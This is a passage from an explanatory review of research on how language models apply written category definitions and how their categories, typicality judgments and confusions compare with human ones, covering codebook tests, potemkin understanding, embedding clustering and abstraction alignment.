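One test by Halterman and Keith checks more directly whether a model follows the written definition. They added a note to a codebook entry saying that the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should reject the label only when both additions are present. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did poorly on this test too. The rule is silly, but it is clear and easy to check, so its wording probably doesn't explain the failure.

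Political codebooks contain many distinctions that ordinary words don't mark. In the PLOVER scheme, announcing a hunger strike against the security forces is coded THREATEN, staging one is coded PROTEST, and ending one after negotiations is coded YIELD. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on such cases. The average F1 rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases.

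But when He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook, 21.2% of the answers changed, although every label and definition stayed the same. Accuracy barely changed (from 0.619 to 0.625), so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the effect of the order.

Their version of the swap test gave very low F1 scores, between 0.064 and 0.191. These scores are hard to interpret because the prompts still contained some of the original label names, which contradicted the new ones. With neutral labels, F1 was 0.57 when the models had short definitions and 0.15 when they had a few labelled examples but no definitions. Leftover names may have helped, but the gap suggests that models can use a definition when no familiar word conflicts with it.

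An experiment on toxic comments comes closest to testing a moved category boundary. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, definitions taken from other datasets. The narrow definitions covered only attacks on people for their race, religion or similar traits, while the broad ones covered any disruptive behaviour in an online game.

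The models' answers shifted in the direction each definition implied. Compared with the datasets' own labels, they flagged too few comments under the narrow definitions, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and too many under the broad ones, by 9 to 13 points. The models' average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, stayed between 85 and 91 whether or not the definition suited the dataset, so it would not alert a user who had pasted the wrong definition into a prompt.

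The models' first answers were also hard to change. Casanova and colleagues first gave each model only the name of the task, then added definitions, examples or both. The additions corrected 34.8% of the initial errors, and only 20.8% of those the model had made with more than 90% confidence. But an "error" is a disagreement with the dataset's label, and the annotators may not have followed their own definition. With one borrowed definition of hate speech, the models reached 82.6% accuracy, slightly above the 82.0% they reached with each dataset's own definition.

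These results fit the idea that a definition can slightly change a familiar category more easily than replace it. The tests used different models and tasks, so they don't prove this.

### When the codebook is at fault

Some disagreements between a model and human coders come from the codebook. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a codebook for classifying statements about European summits, with labels such as credit-claiming and blame-shifting. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, corrected for chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original coders had probably settled difficult cases in discussion without writing down all their decisions. A model that followed the published codebook exactly could therefore score lower than one that guessed the unwritten conventions.

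Halterman and Keith's *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) distinguishes errors caused by an incomplete definition from errors in applying it. A more accurate model reduces only the second kind. If a codebook doesn't mention supportive rallies, a better model will apply the incomplete definition more consistently.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Three doctoral students classified the same texts from the same codebooks, without discussing hard cases. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the texts they disagreed about tended to be the ones the students disagreed about.

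Nakamura and colleagues also found that clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement, both among people and between people and models. Recent models therefore seem to respond to a codebook's wording. But the students, like the models, knew the ordinary meanings of the labels, which could explain much of the agreement. To test this, researchers would have to give recent models a swapped label or a moved boundary, because the tests described above used smaller or older models.

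### Stating a definition and applying it

A user without time for such tests might ask the model what a word means. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) investigates how much a correct answer shows about the model's understanding.

They begin by explaining why exams work for people. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can expose nearly all of their misunderstandings. For example, someone who wrongly believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables (the correct pattern is 5-7-5) will say so when asked for a definition, and will make the same mistake when writing haikus.

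Formally, an interpretation *f* of a concept assigns 1 to every example it counts as valid and 0 to every other, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any person who answers all of them correctly must hold *f*\*. This guarantee covers only interpretations that people hold. If a model can have an interpretation that no person would, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

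"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that could correctly define a concept could also use it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The models then had to identify examples of each concept, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit texts so that they became examples or stopped being examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

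Among concepts that the models had defined correctly, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first number is on a different scale from the other two. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives the wrong answer half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 mean chance:

scaled failure rate = 2 × share of wrong answers

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the classifications were wrong. According to the note to their results, they scaled only the classification figures, so the models got about 40% of the generating and editing tasks wrong. Classifying actually had the lowest error rate. The models also differed widely. When generating examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62%.

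A critic on LessWrong, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people. The objection is a good one, since plenty of people could explain that a Shakespearean sonnet has 14 lines of iambic pentameter and still fail to write one, just as educated adults sometimes misjudge triangles. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure human performance, so their study can't show whether the gap between defining and applying a concept is wider in models. They reply with examples of failures that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make. These examples make the claim plausible but can't show how often people fail.

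They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. This addresses the objection that a single definition is too easy a test, but the study still lacks a human comparison.

The critic also finds it odd that the psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority decided. Whether a worried post is "catastrophizing" may well be a borderline matter, so some of the models' errors could be reasonable disagreements. This doesn't explain errors on haikus or most of the game theory, where the definition determines the answer.

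The critic accuses the researchers of doubling the numbers to make them look bigger, and halves all of them to compensate. Halving is right for classifying, but according to the researchers it understates the errors in generating and editing. Even with the halved figures, the critic accepts that the results are some evidence of a weakness.

To test whether models were consistent, Mancoridis and colleagues had each one produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a newer model that reasons at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. Newer models may therefore be far more consistent, but this doesn't show that their answers are correct. In a further test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them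 and graded the answers. About a third of o3-mini's grades contradicted what it had set out to write, slightly more than the average for all models. All these rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are not error rates for the models of late 2026.

A correct definition shows little more than that the model can produce it, and even less if the user has just supplied the wording. In Halterman and Keith's tests, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B were good at matching a word-for-word definition to its label, but then broke the rules in the same codebook.

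Asking a model for its own definition before supplying one is more informative. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models with a closer explanation tended to classify that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. Similarity accounts for only about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy, so it can help someone choose between models but can't establish that any one of them is accurate.

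The most direct check is to have the model classify cases where the definition and the familiar word give different results. Someone using ETSI's definition of a vehicle, which requires it to be self-propelled, could test the model on several descriptions of pedal bicycles. If the model repeats "self-propelled" and then accepts the bicycles, it is using the everyday category. Running the same cases with the codebook entries in a different order would also show whether its correct answers depend on that order.

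## Language models' categories compared with human judgments

Without a definition, a language model must rely on the categories it learned in training. Researchers study these categories mainly by asking the model questions, such as how typical a robin is as a bird, or by examining its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Words used in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings, so the distance between "robin" and "bird" may show how typical a robin is.

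Comparing a model's embeddings and asking it questions can give different results, even for the same model. Suppose each word has two numbers, the first for how birdlike it is and the second for how often it appears in scientific writing. "Bird" is (3, 1), "robin" is (3, −1) and "penguin" is (2, 1). Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This measure puts the penguin closer to "bird" than the robin (0.99 against 0.80) because it uses both numbers. A model answering a question about typical birds could use the first number alone and choose the robin. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and many of them probably have little to do with any one category. Answers have a different weakness, because they depend on the wording of the question and on how the developers trained the model to respond.

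### Distances between words

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) measured distances in more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took human judgments from the ratings of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The k-means algorithm, which was not given the category names, sorted each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, keeping every item near the centre of its cluster. They then compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance.

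Every model beat chance, with an average AMI of about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec, which dates from 2013 and gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did about as well as many modern models.

The models did much worse on typicality. Most correlations with the human ratings were below 0.2, although Word2Vec's ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 across datasets. The layers that gave the best clusters usually gave even weaker typicality correlations. For comparison, the average ratings of two groups of people in Rosch's research correlated above 0.9.

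The study's text describes the typicality measure as the similarity between an item and the name of its category, but the table captions describe it as the similarity between an item and the centre of a cluster. These could differ a lot, since the word "furniture" appears in different sentences from "chair" and its vector need not lie near the centre of those for chairs and tables. The text also gives an average AMI of about 0.45 for the input layer, before the model processes any context, but in the detailed table BERT-large scores only 0.16 to 0.27 there, and most of the Llama and Qwen scores are below 0.1.

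### Do models compress too much?

Shani and colleagues explain their results by a trade-off. A category saves effort by treating different things alike, but it loses some of the differences between them. They argue that models compress more aggressively than people and lose nuance as a result. Their formula gives each grouping a score, where lower is better:

*L* = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is how many bits of information an item's cluster gives about which item it is. It equals log₂ *N* minus the sum of (*n*/*N*) log₂ *n* over all the clusters, where *N* is the total number of items and *n* is the number in each cluster. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster. Shani and colleagues weight distortion by β, which they set to 1.

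Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 4 and the seal at 5 (the positions are invented). The possible groupings include these:

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each animal alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robin and bat; penguin and seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin and penguin; bat and seal | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| All four together | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

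K-means would choose the second grouping, which separates fliers from swimmers. People who sort the animals into birds and mammals produce the third grouping, which has the worst score. But these scores depend on where the model placed the animals. If the bat and the penguin swap places, as they might in a space based on people's judgments, the grouping into birds and mammals scores 1.25 and the grouping into fliers and swimmers scores 5.

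The real comparison appears to have the same flaw. The formula requires a position for every item, and Shani and colleagues describe no separate space for the human categories, so they presumably scored those in the models' embeddings too. K-means reduces the same spread that the distortion term measures, so for a given number of clusters it should nearly always score better than categories that people drew up without seeing the embeddings. The clusters did score better than the human categories for every model, but that would probably have happened however the models represented meaning.

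A lower *L* also would not show that models compress more. In the example, the two middle groupings have the same complexity and differ only in distortion, the formula's measure of lost meaning. By that measure, the model's grouping preserves more meaning than the human one. Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation (−0.20) between *L* and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, across 13 models. The sample is small, but the result does not suggest that models with a low *L* perform worse.

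The claim that models lose nuance therefore depends on the typicality correlations. These are better evidence because k-means has no built-in advantage in them, but they show only that the nuance is hard to find with cosine similarity. A fairer test of compression would also score both groupings in a space built from human similarity judgments.

### Starting from definitions

A single word can be a poor guide to a concept. "Bat", for example, means both an animal and a piece of sports equipment. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used definitions instead. They showed a model several definitions paired with their words, then a new definition such as "Earth's natural satellite". They recorded the internal state from which the model predicted the matching word. With 24 examples in the prompt, LLaMA3-70B gave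 exactly the right word 89% of the time.

Xu and colleagues then used these internal states to predict several kinds of human judgment. One baseline was FastText, an older system that gives each word a fixed embedding.

| Human judgment | LLaMA3-70B | FastText | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two words (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | – |
| Odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% | 67.7% |
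| Category of an object | 90.6% | 77.9% | – |
| Ratings on features, such as the speed of animals (median correlation) | 0.82 | – | 0.95 |

Of the 52 category-feature pairs in the feature ratings, 48 had correlations above 0.5. The odd-one-out score is less impressive, since guessing would give 33%. The model erred most often where people had relied on colour or texture, which a system trained only on text may have little chance to learn.

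These results look far better than those of Shani and colleagues, who also tested Llama 3 70B, so the choice of model can't be the reason. In their tests, its typicality correlations were about 0.15 in the input layer and between −0.11 and 0.05 at the layer with the best clusters. The method of reading the model must explain part of the difference. A definition specifies which sense of a word is meant, and it often adds information about the category, as "satellite" does for the moon.

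The two teams also set different tasks. Xu and colleagues compared each object with prototypes of categories that people had already labelled. This is easier than finding the categories without help, and even FastText did well at it. They didn't test typicality ratings. Testing how well the definition-based representations predict Rosch's ratings could settle much of the question.

Even a close match between these representations and human judgments would leave some doubt about whether to trust the model. Xu and colleagues point out that models don't necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text, so researchers may be able to extract more from a model than it uses in its answers.

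### Asking about similarity and typicality

Researchers can also test typicality by measuring the probability a model assigns to sentences that place an item in a category. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) did this in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* and found positive but modest correlations with human ratings. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) gives these correlations as 0.24 to 0.41, and cites a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's own ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.60 to 0.64. Asking a model for ratings seems to work better than using indirect measures, though ChatGPT was also a newer and stronger model.

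Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested models by asking them questions, because nobody has a general way to tell which part of a model encodes concepts and because questions allow people and models to take much the same test. They asked each of 77 open models 35,000 times which of two objects was more similar to a third, using a set of 128 objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They used each model's answers to build a map, placing objects close together if the model rated them as similar. They then rotated and rescaled each map to fit one based on 4.7 million human judgments.

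Models with more parameters tended to have more human-like maps (a correlation of 0.45). But size had no clear effect of its own once Studdiford and colleagues adjusted for other ways in which larger models tend to differ. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on examples of requests and good responses. Models trained on images as well as text were slightly less human-like after the same adjustment, although the sample contained few of them.

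These are correlations across existing models, so they don't prove that instruction tuning caused the improvement. The tuning could also have made models better at answering the question without changing their concepts, because a model without this training may continue the text in some other way instead of naming one of the two objects.

Models that scored higher on general benchmarks usually had more human-like maps. The correlation was 0.74 for BigBenchHard, a varied set of difficult tasks, and 0.71 for MMLU. But GPT-5.4 had a less human-like map than some open models with much lower benchmark scores, and FastText did well for such a small, old system.

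### Examples that come to mind

Asking for an example of a category shows which members a model produces most readily. In late 2026, Parikh's *The One-Word Census* reported answers from 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree". Each model answered nearly every prompt eight times. When asked for a tree, models answered "oak" 95% of the time, but only 31% of people named it first. Across 20 categories with human data, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Oranges were the first fruit named by 14% of people, but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

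The human answers came from American students in about 2004, who listed as many examples as they could, so the two tasks were not identical. Counting eight answers from one model also mixes variety within models with variety between them. Parikh therefore counted one answer per model in each of the 14 categories that allowed it, and the gap grew to 75% against 34%. The most common answer was the same for models and students in only 5 of the 14, so the models often converge on a different answer rather than just exaggerating people's preferences. Even so, 92% of the models' answers were things that at least one person had named, and a model that always answers "oak" may still correctly classify a willow as a tree.

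Parikh also followed some open models through training. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer 23% of the time before instruction tuning and 54% after. Before tuning, it already ranked that answer above the other popular ones in 68% of the categories, so tuning seems to have made it more likely to give answers it already ranked highly. Instruction tuning may thus bring a model's similarity judgments closer to people's average while removing much of the variety in its answers.

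Making a language model's output more random doesn't make its word associations vary the way people's do. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), people gave an average of 38.4 different first associations to a word, while Mistral, Llama and Qwen models gave 14.5, 6.8 and 1.4. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, increased the models' averages to 33.8, 27.5 and 2.6, but the associations became less typical of people.

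Pedrotti and colleagues studied narrower categories, such as kinds of dog or drinking glass. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, then gave the same task to eight open models, two of which also handled images. They ranked the answers by how readily people or models produced them. Only about a quarter of the best model's top five answers were also in people's top five. People's top five dogs were the Labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever, whereas five of the models had the bulldog in their top five.

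Some of the models' answers name things that don't seem to exist. For example, Llama-3.1-70B combined parts of real names to invent a "red California fir". Pedrotti and colleagues removed any phrase that never appeared in a large collection of Italian texts, which left 82% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers and 53% of Mistral-7B's. The filter also removed some sensible phrases, such as "chest of drawers for toys", which isn't an established kind of furniture but resembles the categories people make up for a particular goal.

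Llama-3.1-70B did somewhat better when it only had to recognise the more typical of two examples, with its choice determined by which sentence it assigned a higher probability. It chose the example that came to people's minds more readily in 73% of cases when people had named few kinds of a thing and in 61% when they had named many, compared with 50% for guessing. Pedrotti and colleagues don't report how often one group of Italians would match another on either task, so the size of the gap between the models and people is hard to judge. They tested the models before the human answers were published, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

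### Abstract concepts

People can point to a dog or a fir tree, but not to an abstract concept such as justice. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list properties and situations associated with abstract concepts. Their first experiment used 293 nouns from a German study, translated into English. Another language model sorted each answer into one of four types: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal associations. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

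Chlapanis and colleagues correlated how often models and people used each of the four types across the 293 words, then averaged the four correlations. The best model scored about 0.38, GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.26. The estimated score between two groups of people was 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. In a second experiment, with 235 other abstract words and a different coding scheme, the best model scored about 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people.

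The human ceiling is demanding because it compares groups. Each model answered ten times, but its answers may be more like one person's answers on ten days than the answers of ten people. One person would probably correlate with a group at well below 0.97. This can't fully explain the gap between models and people, because models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The automatic coding doesn't explain the gap either. When two authors recoded three models' answers by hand, the correlation rose by only 0.014 on average.

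The same models did far better when they rated words directly. In a third experiment, they rated how strongly each of 751 nouns related to 14 dimensions, such as emotion, colour and morality. The best correlation was 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. For the 93 words used in both this experiment and the first, models reached 78% of the ceiling when rating and 32% when listing properties.

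The study by Chlapanis and colleagues is the clearest evidence that the way researchers ask affects how human a model seems. A model can give "justice" an emotion rating close to people's but leave emotion out when asked what justice brings to mind. A rating questionnaire would therefore overstate how human-like a model is when it writes freely about justice. Larger models were better at the ratings but showed no reliable improvement in listing properties. Models without instruction tuning were moderately more human-like at listing, the opposite of what Studdiford and colleagues found for similarity judgments. However, Chlapanis and colleagues had to show those models examples first, which may have influenced their answers.

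### Broad and fine distinctions

Agreement also depends on how finely the categories divide things. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compares leading models with expert reviewers who decide which sense a word has in a sentence. With WordNet's fine sense distinctions, the reviewers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.600 and with the model at 0.551. When similar senses were merged, the figures rose to 0.805 and 0.812. GPT-5.5 had helped choose the sentences, which might have favoured it, but Claude and Gemini, which had not, did equally well on the merged senses.

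On broad word senses, a leading model agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does. It does slightly worse on fine senses, but the experts often disagreed about those too. These results are much closer to human performance than those on typicality or abstract concepts, probably because the model is given a sentence for context and a fixed list of dictionary senses to choose from.

One overall score can hide large differences between categories. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares how models and people apply 28 labels, most of them emotions, to texts. Depending on the model, correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, but only from 0.05 to 0.18 for realization. Models tended to do better where the wording clearly signals the emotion. Gratitude often comes with the word "thanks", whereas a reader usually has to infer that someone has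 just realized something.

### Should a model copy people's inconsistencies?

Some human judgments are inconsistent with one another, and a model that matched people perfectly would reproduce the inconsistencies. *Modeling Human Decision-making* (2018) gives two examples from Hampton's data. People gave a razor a membership score of 0.63 as a weapon and 0.78 as a tool, but 0.83 as both. They gave an ashtray 0.70 as a home furnishing and 0.30 as furniture, but only 0.25 as either.

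Hampton's students also accepted that car seats are chairs and that chairs are furniture, but denied that car seats are furniture. Direct tests of whether language models do the same seem to be lacking. The nearest evidence is about generics, which are general statements without "all" or "some". People accept "lions have manes" but reject "lions are male", even though more lions are male than have manes. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, tested 12 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, against a formula that an earlier team had fitted to people's ratings:

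*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01*PC*

*A* is how acceptable the statement is, from −3 to 3. *P* is how common the property is within the kind, from 0 to 100. *C* is how strongly the property points to that kind rather than a similar one, from −3 to 3. When *P* is 5, the formula gives an *A* of about 1.2 (accept) if *C* is 2.5 and −1.6 (reject) if *C* is 0. When *P* is 100, it gives 2.6 and 2.2 for the same values of *C*, so *C* hardly matters. The larger effect of *C* when *P* is low explains why people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes do.

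The models generally combined the two factors in the same direction as people, and in the larger models the effect was close to the human one in strength. Most of the larger models also rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, although most Canadians are right-handed. The models differed from people in giving almost no extra weight to striking or dangerous properties, even though they could identify them. Theories of human judgment hold that people accept a generic on less evidence if it describes such a property. The models' ratings depended most on whether they judged the statement to be factually true.

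Abassy and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people who accept "ducks lay eggs" often go on to accept "all ducks lay eggs", which is false because drakes don't, and that language models overgeneralise in a similar way. Models therefore seem to share at least one human inconsistency, though this doesn't show how they would classify car seats.

Whether a model should copy such judgments depends on its purpose. A model that predicts survey answers should reproduce all of them, including the razor's 0.83, because people will give those answers, but a model that counts stock should not, because a shop can't have more items that are both weapons and tools than it has tools.

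The inconsistencies also differ in kind. People who say that chairs are furniture but car seats aren't are probably right about both, if Hampton is correct that they mean chairs are typically furniture. An assistant helping someone search for furniture should therefore leave out car seats. Telling a user that all ducks lay eggs would be harder to defend, because most people would withdraw that claim once reminded of male ducks. For most uses, a model should match people's judgments about particular cases and treat their general statements as having exceptions. It should copy their mistakes only when its job is to predict them.

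## Comparing a model's confusions with a human hierarchy

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, so labeling a maple as an oak lowers a classifier's score as much as labeling it as a motorcycle. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) grades a mistake by finding the lowest category in the WordNet hierarchy that contains both the right and the wrong answer. For the oak, that category is a kind of tree, while for the motorcycle it is something as broad as "object", so the motorcycle mistake is worse.

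*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities a model gives to all possible answers, not just the answer it picks, with a human abstraction graph. This graph is a hierarchy, written by people, that links specific concepts to more general ones.

### From probabilities to a score

The method first matches each of the model's possible answers to a concept in the graph, usually at the lowest level. For a given picture, each of these concepts gets the probability the model assigns to the matching answer. Each parent then gets the sum of its children's probabilities, up to the top of the graph. If a model assigns 60% to "maple", 20% to "oak" and 20% to "willow", their parent "trees" gets 100%.

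The last step measures how much uncertainty disappears on the way up. The measure is entropy, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

For a 60/20/20 split, this is 0.44 + 0.46 + 0.46, or about 1.37 bits. What happens at the next level depends on which classes share the probability:

| Classes with 60%, 20% and 20% | Parents | Entropy of classes | Entropy of parents |
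|---|---|---|---|
| Maple, oak, willow | trees 100% | 1.37 | 0 |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | fish 60%, aquatic mammals 40% | 1.37 | 0.97 |
| Elephant, mushroom, rocket | three parents with 60%, 20% and 20% | 1.37 | 1.37 |

Abstraction match is the average drop in entropy over a set of pictures, and it can also be given as a percentage. It is 100% in the first row, 29% in the second and 0% in the third. Someone who saw only the three probabilities would think the model was equally uncertain in every row.

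The score needs a baseline, because grouping answers can never increase entropy and often reduces it by chance. Suppose a model has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over 100 classes in 20 equal groups. Grouping reduces its entropy from 6.64 bits to 4.32, which gives a match score of 35%. In bits, this drop is larger than the one for the trees. A fair test would compare the real hierarchy with one that has the same shape but randomly shuffled classes.

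Boggust and colleagues define two more measures. One of them, subgraph preference, compares two parts of the graph, such as "painter and everything below it" and "everything above painter". It is the share of cases in which the highest value in the first part exceeds the highest value in the second.

Concept co-confusion measures how far a model divides its probability between two concepts. It is the entropy of their two values, summed over all cases and divided by the total an even split would give. A 60/40 split scores 0.97 and a 90/10 split scores 0.47. The formula works less well when the two values don't add up to 1. As printed, it gives 0.44 for values of 0.6 and 0, even though the model gave the second concept no probability.

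### Mistakes on small pictures

Boggust and colleagues first tried the method on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of tiny pictures in 20 groups. The classifier was right 67.7% of the time. The hierarchy explained its confusions about people and trees well. For babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74% of the uncertainty disappeared at the parent group "people". If a system only has to detect people, its mistakes about their age or sex may not matter.

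For nearly half of all pictures, the model settled on a single class or at least a single group, but these pictures accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. Half of its mistakes came from pictures for which it spread its probability over four or more unrelated concepts.

These figures partly measure the model's confidence rather than its fit with the hierarchy. They imply that the model was wrong about one time in eight when it settled on a class or group, and about two times in three when it spread its probability widely. A model is usually wrong more often when it spreads its probability widely, whatever the hierarchy, so the comparison doesn't show that a poor fit caused the mistakes.

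### Sharks, whales and dolphins

For one test picture, the model divided its probability among shark, whale and dolphin. CIFAR-100 puts sharks under fish and the other two under aquatic mammals, so the score counts this as a partial mismatch. But all three are large sea animals, and a 32-by-32-pixel picture rarely shows gills or a blowhole. The mismatch could mean that the model learned a bad category or that the hierarchy is the wrong one for sorting pictures.

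Sometimes the hierarchy is clearly at fault. CIFAR-100 allows exactly five classes per group, so its designers had to split vehicles into two groups, with buses in one and streetcars in the other, alongside rockets and lawn-mowers. A model that splits its probability between bus and streetcar gets no credit, though few people would find the confusion strange.

Human mistakes on the same pictures help in judging the harder cases. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), online workers labelled the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-100. The classes were arranged in groups slightly different from CIFAR-100's own, with streetcars placed alongside buses. The workers chose a different class from the official one 40.2% of the time and a different group 25.6% of the time, so nearly two-thirds of their mistakes crossed a group boundary. They often confused fish with aquatic mammals, and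 sharks with whales, dolphins and trout.

Some of these answers were not really mistakes, such as "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish. The workers were also paid by the task, so they had a reason to hurry. Even so, a model that confuses sharks with whales in these pictures is making an error that people also make.

The workers' answers also cast doubt on the method's underlying assumption that a model's confusions reveal its concepts. Someone who mistakes a blurred whale for a shark needn't believe that whales are fish. Boggust and colleagues reply that uncertainty reflects how the model understands the concept, whether it comes from too little training or from a picture that people also find ambiguous. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict the model's mistakes on similar pictures, but it is much weaker as evidence about the model's categories. A better test would use large,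 clear photographs, because blur could not then explain why the model still divided its probability between sharks and whales.

The method also reveals less as a model becomes more confident, because there is less entropy to reduce, and none when the model gives one class 100% probability. Boggust and colleagues suggest reading a model's concepts from its internal activity instead.

Whether to change the model or the hierarchy depends on the purpose. A fisheries inspector needs to tell sharks from dolphins, and should train the model on better pictures. A lifeguard who wants a warning about any large animal near the beach could reasonably add a category that covers both. But the reason for the new category has to come from the lifeguard's job, because a hierarchy redrawn to fit the model's confusions will produce a high score without showing that the model groups things as people do.

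### Professions and places

Boggust and colleagues next tested five language models, versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on sentences with a missing word. For "Lake Louise Ski Resort is located in ___", the existing benchmark has two correct answers, one specific (Alberta) and one general (Canada), and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. Boggust and colleagues added other answers from WordNet, which gave more than 1,500 concepts on nine levels for professions.

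The larger BERT model preferred the specific place 42% of the time when the comparison used one answer of each kind, and a specific place 97% of the time when it used all the specific and general answers in the graph. GPT-2's preference for specific answers fell slightly for professions (from 57% to 52%) and places (from 48% to 45%), which are exceptions to Boggust and colleagues' conclusion that language models strongly prefer specific answers. The choice of hierarchy may also explain some of the shift toward specific answers. WordNet's general terms for professions include "communicator", which hardly anyone would write in the blank, so a specific word can easily score higher.

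They also measured how often a model ranked a correct answer at any level above every wrong answer of the same type. This is in effect a lenient accuracy score, and it ranged from under 1% to 27%.

Three language-model researchers then explored the results in an interactive display. In one example, a model had labelled a composer called Push Button as a photographer. The model had assigned all of its probability to kinds of artist, so "artist" would have been a correct and confident answer. One researcher proposed building systems that give the most specific answer whose total probability passes a threshold.

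Another was surprised that a model often divided its probability between "lawyer" and "painter", which seem to have little in common. The researchers suspected that the two words occur together in the training data, but had not checked. A third noticed that "professional" received some probability in all 4,994 cases and thought the word might be overused in the data. A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the value for "professional" includes the probability of every occupation that WordNet lists beneath it.

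### Hospital codes

The same calculation can be done without a model. Boggust and colleagues applied it to 3,372 clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records that researchers use to train systems for assigning medical codes. They replaced the probabilities with counts, so each concept's value was the number of codes that human coders had assigned to it or to anything below it. The graph was ICD-9, an older version of the International Classification of Diseases, with 21,116 concepts on seven levels.

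Two professional coders and two people who oversee the use of ICD codes examined the results. One coder thought the mix of codes looked right, since a single visit might produce twenty diagnosis codes, two procedure codes and perhaps one code for other circumstances. The other coder noticed many codes for heart and hormonal diseases and very few for pregnancy and childbirth. That is plausible for a large hospital, but the two ICD managers worried that a model trained on these records would do badly in a maternity clinic.

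Co-confusion means something different here, because a note can correctly have two codes when the patient has both illnesses. For instance, the experts expected hormonal and metabolic diseases to occur alongside high blood pressure, since many people with diabetes develop it.

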